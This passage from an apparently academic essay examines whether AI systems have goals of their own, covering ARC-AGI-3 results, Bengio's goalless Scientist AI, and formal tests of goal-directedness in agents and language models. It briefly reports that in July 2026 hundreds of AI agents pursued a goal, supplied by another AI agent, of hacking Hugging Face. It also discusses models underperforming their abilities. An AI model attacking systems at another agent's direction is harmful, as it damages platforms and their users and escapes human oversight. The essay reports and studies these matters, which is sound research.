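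Redrawing this boundary doesn't change what the program does, so it can't make the program more intelligent. How well the goals are selected can make a difference. An agent that picks goals by its learning progress will master more skills in the same time than one that picks them at random, provided that progress is a good guide to what it can learn. Self-set goals then contribute to intelligence under a success definition, without any extra condition.

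This benefit is difficult to measure. Researchers can't easily test an agent on its own goals, because they don't know in advance what these will be, and an agent that sets itself easy goals would score well. Colas and colleagues suggest letting the agent explore freely and then giving it tasks chosen by people. Ideally, it would do better on them than an agent trained only for those tasks. But they add that free exploration isn't really meant to improve later performance, just as children don't play to prepare for a particular job.

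### Games that don't state their aim

A machine may also have to work out what goal it has been set. ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of puzzle benchmarks based on Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning, tests this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes its design. The player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game with abstract graphics and no instructions. To win, the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The games rely only on basic knowledge that everyone has, and people can solve all of them.

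GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, scored 62.7% on these games in September 2026 in one test setup and 99.9% in another. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the second kind of setup. The winner of a separate competition for open-source programs that can run offline scored 72.56%.

The setups differ in what information they carry over from one move to the next. A language model needs surrounding software, called a harness, that passes it information and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects to save. The other harness also keeps the model's reasoning and compresses long records so that they fit in the model's input. At a medium level of reasoning effort, the difference was even larger, 38.6% against 98.4%.

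Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard. With preserved reasoning and compression enabled, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% by itself and 100% inside a larger NVIDIA system (NVIDIA, 2026).

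Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for Astra's higher score. This seems too harsh on Astra, because the harness preserves reasoning that the model produced. A person who forgot their thoughts after every move and had only a few notes to go by would also play badly, and if they got their memory back, nobody would say that it had solved the puzzle. It is fairer to credit the model and harness together. An agent needs a record of what it has tried to work out an unstated goal, and a model without a good memory may perform below its ability.

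Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a small set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the situation and plan its moves. This is what one would expect of an agent that builds a world model and uses it to evaluate options, though the written rules are only partial evidence that Astra used them to choose its moves.

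ARC Prize calls one of the abilities it tests "goal-setting", but the designers of each game have already decided what counts as winning, and the player has to discover that goal rather than choose one. Someone who understood a game perfectly but preferred to make pretty patterns with the pieces would score nothing. The results therefore show that machines can infer a goal from very little evidence, which only people used to do well, but not whether a machine would form a goal of its own in a game that had none.

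An autotelic agent would act in such a game, because it could set itself the task of making a pattern and practise until it succeeded. But it might never win an ordinary ARC-AGI-3 game, because the learning-progress rule doesn't favour the designers' goal over any other.

### The designer's motive

The main objection to calling these goals the machine's own is that they all serve a motive that a designer built in. The robot arm stacks blocks because stacking gives it learning progress, and it pursues learning progress because a designer programmed it to. It can't reject that motive, just as the self-driving taxi can't reject the goal it was given.

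Some theories of autonomy accept this description but don't see it as a defect. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of a book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, says that an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to goals it already has. Such an agent needs some goals to begin with, and Hume would have said the same about people.

The objection is also slightly wrong about how the robot arm works. Learning progress determines which goal the arm selects, but once it has selected stacking, its policy tries to maximize the score for stacking, which doesn't depend on progress. Schmidtz's student doesn't practise medicine for the sake of her original motive either, but she keeps caring about medicine after choosing it, whereas the arm drops stacking as soon as it stops improving. For the system as a whole, then, stacking is an instrumental goal.

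The usual reply to the objection is that evolution did the same to humans, who didn't choose to feel hunger, curiosity or affection for their children. Castelfranchi lists both evolution and design as sources of inborn goals, and Colas and colleagues note that the human drive to acquire skills came from a process that favoured reproductive success. If a motive that came from evolution can still be a person's own, a motive that came from an engineer can presumably be a machine's own.

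This comparison is more accurate if we separate a motive from what produced it. A curious child explores the garden with no further purpose, even if curiosity evolved because it led to more descendants. Similarly, an engineer may give a robot curiosity in order to sell more robots, but the robot, like the child, has no further purpose in exploring.

Evolution has no intentions and an engineer does, so one could say that the robot is carrying out somebody's plan and the child isn't. This difference in where their motives came from may matter for deciding who is responsible for the result, but it doesn't seem to affect whether the agent is intelligent. Suppose that engineers built an exact copy of a person, with all the same desires. The two would think and act alike, so it would be strange to say that the original's love of music was her own and the copy's wasn't.

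*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) defends a version of the objection that doesn't depend on intentions. Things matter to organisms because organisms have to keep themselves alive and depend on their surroundings to do so. A machine that doesn't maintain itself this way is a tool, and Bruiger concludes that its intelligence belongs to its creators. Genuine autonomy might require something like natural selection, which would be wasteful to carry out with robots and could produce machines whose goals conflict with ours.

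A robot arm's intelligence doesn't necessarily belong to the people who built it, even if Bruiger is right that nothing matters to the arm. The engineers behind Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov themselves, and Astra worked out games that were new to it. In these cases the goal may come from the creators, but the machine has the ability to reach it. Calling that ability "derived" describes its history, and human abilities also have a history.

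The reply from evolution shows that a motive can be a machine's own without the machine having chosen it, but not that the machine can choose its final goals. People don't choose their most basic motives either, so a definition of intelligence that required such a choice would exclude them too.

People do have two advantages over the robot arm. They have many conflicting motives, and they can consider which to act on, as Frankfurt's addict does. The robot arm has a single rule and cannot represent it as something to evaluate. People also come to value for their own sake things they first wanted as means. Someone might take up running to lose weight, for example, and still be running years after losing it. Castelfranchi lists this as one source of new final goals. In Luck and d'Inverno's account of the philosopher Aaron Sloman's work, a subgoal can become an end because the agent has lost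 the information about why it wanted it. A machine could easily lose that information too, but this is a poor way to choose a final goal.

None of these advantages depends on having evolved. A designer could in principle give a machine conflicting motives and the ability to examine them, though the machine might then prefer to keep the motives it had, in line with the arguments about goal preservation.

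### Intelligence without goals of its own

Some researchers would rather build highly intelligent machines that have no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe agency as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They think developers have pursued agency along with intelligence mainly because humans have both. They fear a very capable agent with almost any goal could become as dangerous as Omohundro's chess computer, since people can't yet specify goals precisely enough to rule out harmful ways of reaching them.

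Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting on it. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. The other part answers questions by calculating how probable each answer is, given those theories. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so the system shouldn't become confident in one theory when another fits the data just as well.

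Such a system could help to design experiments without having any goals. Suppose two theories of a disease both predict that a drug will work in half of patients, but one predicts that a second drug will work in 90% of them and the other predicts 10%. The system's probabilities show that testing the second drug would do far more to decide between the theories. The system could also act as a guardrail for other machines. If an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of serious harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is below a limit people have set.

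A system that only makes predictions can still influence events. For example, people who believe its election forecast may vote differently, and a system rewarded for accuracy might learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on an objective that doesn't depend on how its predictions affect the world, and have it answer as if it did not exist or could not affect anything. They expect more computing power to make the system more accurate and safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective.

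If a Scientist AI worked as intended, many people would call it intelligent, although it would have no goals of its own. It would have beliefs, and it could compare the likely results of options described to it. This suggests that generating goals is part of agency and isn't necessary for intelligence. Someone who defines intelligence by success could object that the system never achieves anything in the world. It would make predictions without acting on them, like Chen's forecaster who leaves the umbrella at home. But it would successfully answer questions on a wide range of subjects, and the people who asked could use the answers.

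Understanding may be hard to keep separate from agency in practice. Someone could write a short program that lists possible actions, queries the Scientist AI for the one most likely to achieve a certain result, and carries it out. The combination would be a goal-based agent like the taxi, even though the program adds very little intelligence. Bengio and colleagues accept that people may connect the Scientist AI to agents, and intend the guardrail partly for that case. The Scientist AI could calculate which experiment would reveal most about a disease, but it would have no preference about which disease to study, so its user would have to choose.

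## Testing an artificial system for beliefs and goals

The designers of a Scientist AI want it to have beliefs but no goals of its own, so they would need a way to test for both. Its scores on a set of tasks can't settle this. A system may fail because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying, as when a parent lets a small child win at chess. It may also succeed without having any goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as any engineer could, but it isn't trying to.

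Writers on goal-directed systems keep returning to five properties that might distinguish such systems from rocks:

- The goal is more than an arbitrary utility function, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function.
- Assuming that the system has the goal helps people to predict it.
- The system changes its behaviour when circumstances change, so that it still tends towards the goal.
- It takes account of distant consequences.
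- It pursues the goal efficiently, given what it is able to do.

A rat that presses a lever to get the next pellet has a goal in the ordinary sense, even though the pellet comes at once. Only researchers in AI safety put much weight on distant consequences, because many of the dangers they worry about involve long-term plans. A system can also have a goal without being good at achieving it. A weak chess player can want to win as much as a strong one, but if a player never made a sensible move, nobody would have a reason to think they wanted to win.

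### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. It takes a record of everything a system has observed and done and gives the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. They define a device as a system that follows a rule linking what it observes to what it does, and an agent as one that tries to maximize some utility function, perhaps with mistakes.

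The calculation compares how well the two kinds of description predict the record. Let *L_agent* be the probability that the agent descriptions together gave to the system's actual moves, and *L_device* the same for the device descriptions. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{L_{agent}}{L_{agent} + L_{device}}$$

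Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. The device hypothesis is that it reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. The scores below are the natural logarithm of 1/*L*, so a lower score means better predictions.

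| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Likelier description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

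When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the scores differ by 6.85. The agent description therefore makes its moves about 940 (e^6.85) times more probable than the other description does, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9%. The test also classifies the triangle as an agent when it takes the slow route, because the balloon was hard to reach, so the test distinguishes limited ability from having no goal.

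The result depends on which descriptions the tester includes. The triangle that changes its mind counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. If agents had to keep a single goal, its score would be 92.1 and it would count as a device. The test gives the random walk a 92% probability of being a device, although neither description predicts it well.

A thermostat is a borderline case on this test, because the mechanical description ("if the room is too cold, start heating") and the goal-based one ("keep the room near the set temperature") are about equally short. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead is a clearer case of an agent, because its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers and its goal-based description can be as short as "it wants to win". So a system can look very much like an agent on this test without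 comparing any options before it acts.

Kenton and colleagues object that the test uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The test also reveals little when the behaviour is very simple. If a system makes one choice between left and right, "it goes left" is so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten the description.

### Changing what the actions do

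Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world in a different way. Their method uses the results of experiments in which someone changes how parts of the environment work and records what the system then does. From these results, it produces a diagram that shows which variables are decisions and which outcomes the system aims at with those decisions.

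Their example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, against 0.3 if it heads left. If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, heading left becomes the better choice, again with a probability of 0.7. A mouse that learns about the new ice and starts heading left is an agent under this definition, and getting the cheese is its objective.

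The same experiment works on a thermostat that switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees. Someone replaces the heater with a cooler on the same wire.

| Room temperature | Thermostat with the heater | Same thermostat with the cooler | Person who wants 20 degrees and knows about the cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 degrees | On | On | Off |
| 22 degrees | Off | Off | On |

If a thermostat's heater is replaced with a cooler, the thermostat switches on the cooler at 18 degrees and keeps it running as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the same example to illustrate why a system that copes with such changes needs a world model.

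But if the thermostat's designers had known that it would control a cooler, they would have made it switch on above 20 degrees instead. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way. After training, the program's policy is fixed and won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the agent is the whole training process. A language model may be different, because it may adapt without further training if someone tells it in the prompt that the heater is now a cooler.

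The definition correctly excludes the rock, which doesn't grow when the pipe gets wider. But a system with only stored values can pass, because this test, unlike devaluation, allows it to learn from new experience. A system can also fail simply because it doesn't know what has changed. A person who hadn't heard about the cooler would also leave it running for a while, so the tester has to make sure the system had a fair chance to find out.

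### How much evidence of a goal?

Kenton's method gives only a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The inputs are a system's policy, an environment in which the tester can also try other policies, and a utility function that the system might be maximizing. The output is how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that utility function than by guessing at random.

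The observer can't assume that the system always picks the best action, because a poor player may still want to win. For each level of success, the observer therefore considers the most random policy that reaches that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d']}}$$

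where *E[U | d]* is the expected utility of action *d*, and β is how strongly expected utility affects the choice. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. With *n* possible actions, the score is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\ E\big[\ln \pi_\beta(d)\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

with the average taken over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires β = ln 2. The average log probability this policy gives to the mouse's moves is (0.8 × ln 0.8) + (0.2 × ln 0.2) = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score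 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be accidental than consistent pursuit, and a minus sign could distinguish the two. The thermostat shows how far this measure is from Kenton's definition. Suppose the room is equally often at 18 and 22 degrees, and a change towards 20 is worth +1 and a change away −1. The thermostat scores 0.69, the highest possible score, whether it has the heater or the cooler.

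An easy goal also lowers the score, because reaching it is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal in a small grid from one square to four, even optimal policies scored lower. When they searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, but the best fit was a narrower goal than the real one. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked the same as if those were the only goal squares.

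The measure can't always distinguish final goals from instrumental ones either. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate result, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the outcome. If the lecturer's choices affect whether she teaches only through whether she is on campus by ten, she will score at least as high for being on campus by then as for teaching. This can help people detect a long-term plan early, because a system working towards something next week will also seem to have a goal for tomorrow. But we can't tell from the score which of the two goals the system would give up for the other.

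### Does the answer depend on the observer?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires first choosing a reference frame, and that the system itself doesn't settle this choice.

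It can be difficult to decide where an agent ends and its environment begins. In the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, it makes sense for some activities to count the stick as part of the person. Similarly, a programmer could treat a whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the rest as part of the environment. On Kenton's method, whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the tester puts in the causal model. Even a broken thermostat that always gives 20 degrees behaves as if it had the goal of giving 20 degrees. A policy that turns left at a red light and right at a green one adapts to its surroundings in one sense, but in another it follows a single rule that never changes.

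All three formal tests depend on choices of this kind.

| Test | What the tester chooses | How the choice can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | Which goals and rules to consider | A system that switches goals looks like a device if agents must keep one goal |
| Adapting to new effects | Which variables to include | A thermostat is part of an agent only if the model includes its designers |
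| Maximum entropy | What the goal might be about | Every policy without randomness gets the highest score for the "goal" of acting as it does |

MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. A tester who overlooks the system's actual goal can also get a misleadingly low score.

The choice of frame seems less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues claim, because the right frame depends on the question. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but a police officer should measure it relative to the road. Similarly, the frame should leave out a thermostat's designers if the question is whether the installed thermostat will cope with a cooler, but include them if the question is why thermostats suit the houses they are in. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible guide to choosing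 a frame, but leave a precise theory of frames to later work.

It can be useful to ask where a goal came from both for a single AI agent and for the group it belongs to. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent had supplied this goal, and no human had. The goal therefore came from outside each hacker but from within the whole group of agents, which includes the one that supplied it.

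The tests can still be useful despite this argument, but a tester should report the frame along with the result. The same applies to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because its rankings depend on the choice of reference machine.

### Ability and effort in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities and resources for a given goal. They compare how well a model does with how well it could have done:

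$$GD = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

*R* is the model's average result, *R₀* is the result of choosing at random, and *R_c* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the highest possible tower from two of five blocks, and random pairs average 15 cm. A model that could average 17 cm but averages 16 scores 0.5. Another model is bad at measuring and could average only 15.8 cm. If it reaches that average, it scores 1 despite building lower towers, because it makes full use of its abilities.

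To estimate *R_c*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure them as often as it liked, though each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated a builder that made errors as large as the model's and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

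The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most of the models performed below their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once and built a poor arrangement. It apparently had the knowledge and ability to do better, so this looks like a lack of effort.

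The scores also differed from plain success. On the task with the random actions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to doing as well as they could, though no model performed perfectly. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. In a separate test, urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but did not bring it close to its full ability. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

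A low score may reflect a competing goal rather than indifference to the task. Developers may have trained the model to keep its output short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring the same block ten times. Stopping early can be sensible, as it is for someone who takes a good flat instead of searching for the best one. The formula doesn't account for time saved, so it can't distinguish a sensible compromise from a lack of effort. Scores can also be too high. If a model doesn't fully use its abilities even in the small tests, those tests will underestimate its abilities, and it will seem to use them fully. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones.

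These models are also old now. Levine reports that in 2019 AI systems completed half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person seconds, and that by May 2026 they completed half of those that would take a skilled person about sixteen hours. A system that habitually settled for one rough measurement would probably fail at tasks that long, so newer models may well use more of their abilities, at least in programming.

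### A language model's map of a maze

Everitt and colleagues tested only how hard models pursue goals stated in the prompt. Identifying a system's other goals is harder because, as Levine notes, many combinations of goal and world model fit the same behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, is a small open-weight model from OpenAI. It was given a text map of a grid with walls and asked to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so the model seemed to respond to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

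Keys were an exception. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. It still picked up the key in 17% of runs when there was no door to unlock, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress, as in games. The experiment doesn't show whether this was a weak preference for keys, a false belief that the key would help, or something like a habit. Researchers could vary the experiment by telling the model that it loses points for picking up a key.

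To look for beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what is in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. It got about 70% of the squares right. It missed many of the walls, but it placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then checked the model's moves against the probe's map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this map. Many of the model's mistakes could therefore result from pursuing the goal with an imprecise map of the grid.

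The figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, which is odd if the decoded map was guiding them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the probe loses information when its output is limited to a single square for the goal. They found a better fit when they allowed several candidate squares, but allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as right.

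To check whether this information guides the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity recorded when it processed a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the part of the input that described the grid or just before the model gave its answer. So the model contains information about the maze, but nobody has shown that it uses the map the probe reads to choose its moves. The evidence is better for a model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 to predict moves in the board game Othello. Arghal and colleagues report that this model's internal representation of the board affects its predictions.

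The probe results also suggest that the model may plan ahead. A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 42% of the time before the model began its written reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, though a simple guess might do better because routes often continue in the same direction. But the probe predicted long sequences better before the reasoning than after it. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning may shift the model from roughly planning the route to choosing the next step.

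### Preferences as expectations

In active inference, a theory from neuroscience, a preference is a kind of expectation. The agent has a goal distribution *g*, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to have, and it acts to make those observations come true. Someone whose goal distribution strongly favours a body temperature of 37 degrees finds being cold surprising and puts on a coat. In Levine's version, the agent picks the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

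$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t E\big[-\ln g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t)$$

Here *x_t* is what the agent observes at step *t*, *z_t* is the hidden state of the world, and *I* is how much the agent expects to learn about that state from the observation.

Suppose *g* assigns 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold. Then −ln *g* is 0.11 for feeling warm and 2.30 for feeling cold. The agent expects to be warm with probability 0.95 if it wears a coat and 0.4 if it doesn't. The expected value of −ln *g* is therefore 0.22 with the coat and 1.42 without it. If the two options are equally informative, the agent chooses the one with the lower value and wears the coat.

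Apart from the information term, this is the same as maximizing expected utility with ln *g* as the utility. The information term makes the agent curious, so it will give up some expected utility to learn more about the world. Critics have asked why an agent that avoids surprise wouldn't sit in a dark, quiet room. The usual answer is that the agent avoids observations that are unlikely under its goal distribution, not ones it merely failed to predict, and that it would learn nothing in a dark room.

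Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use the theory of active inference to define agency by three criteria. An agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can explain its actions by those beliefs and desires. A system built on active inference meets the criteria by design, because it stores beliefs and preferences separately and anyone can inspect them. Wilson and colleagues also measure an agent's "empowerment", which is how much its actions can affect what it will observe, and use it to distinguish low from high agency in a simple maze. Empowerment is a better measure of influence than of desire, since a system could control everything it observes without preferring anything.

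The criteria are harder to apply to a language model, because its beliefs and preferences aren't labelled. Someone could fit an active inference model to its behaviour, but many pairs of beliefs and preferences would again fit equally well. Wilson and colleagues also say that if an active inference agent behaves oddly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or assumptions and never in how it decides. That may be true of an agent an engineer has built this way, but the claim would be empty if applied to an unknown system, because no behaviour could count against the system's rationality.

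### Stored goals, profiles and minimum requirements

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes experiments to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores a goal and keeps it stable. A thermostat seems to have such a mechanism. Turning the dial from 20 to 23 changes its target temperature in all conditions, while opening a window leaves the setting unchanged. But the thermostat fails Kenton's test because it can't find a new way to reach the stored temperature. Storing a goal is therefore different from choosing suitable means to achieve it, and a tester should look for both. Arghal's experiments changed the model's belief about where the goal square was. Testing for a stored goal would require finding and changing whatever makes the model head for that square at all.

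*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes replacing a single success score with five scores between 0 and 1. They measure sensitivity to context, consistency over time, coordination of different tools and kinds of input, revision of plans after feedback, and monitoring of one's own progress. For each score, the tester disturbs the task and observes the system's response. To test consistency, for instance, the tester inserts a fact that contradicts an earlier one and checks whether the system notices. To test revision, the tester makes a tool return different kinds of error. A system that repeats the same call whatever the error behaves like an animal acting out of habit, while one that adjusts to the type of error seems to be using a model of what went wrong.

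Two agents that complete the same number of tasks could have very different profiles, and Upreti and colleagues expect these differences to predict how each will fail in use, though they haven't yet tested this. They report mixed evidence on whether language models monitor themselves. Models tend to state higher confidence when they are right, as one would expect if they had something like graded beliefs about their own answers. But a study of sixteen models found that this self-knowledge often fails to carry over to other kinds of task or to change after feedback. A model may also have a signal that it is probably wrong but not use it when choosing what to do.

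None of the five scores covers the system's goals. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) includes goals among its three minimum requirements for an agent. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue objectives through multi-step plans, and keep a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it makes no plans. Systems that meet all three requirements can still differ in degree, for example in how independently they work or how complex their goals are.

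Bent allows somebody else to set all of an agent's final goals. The requirements for agency exclude a basic chatbot that answers each question separately and remembers nothing, even if it can answer very hard questions correctly.
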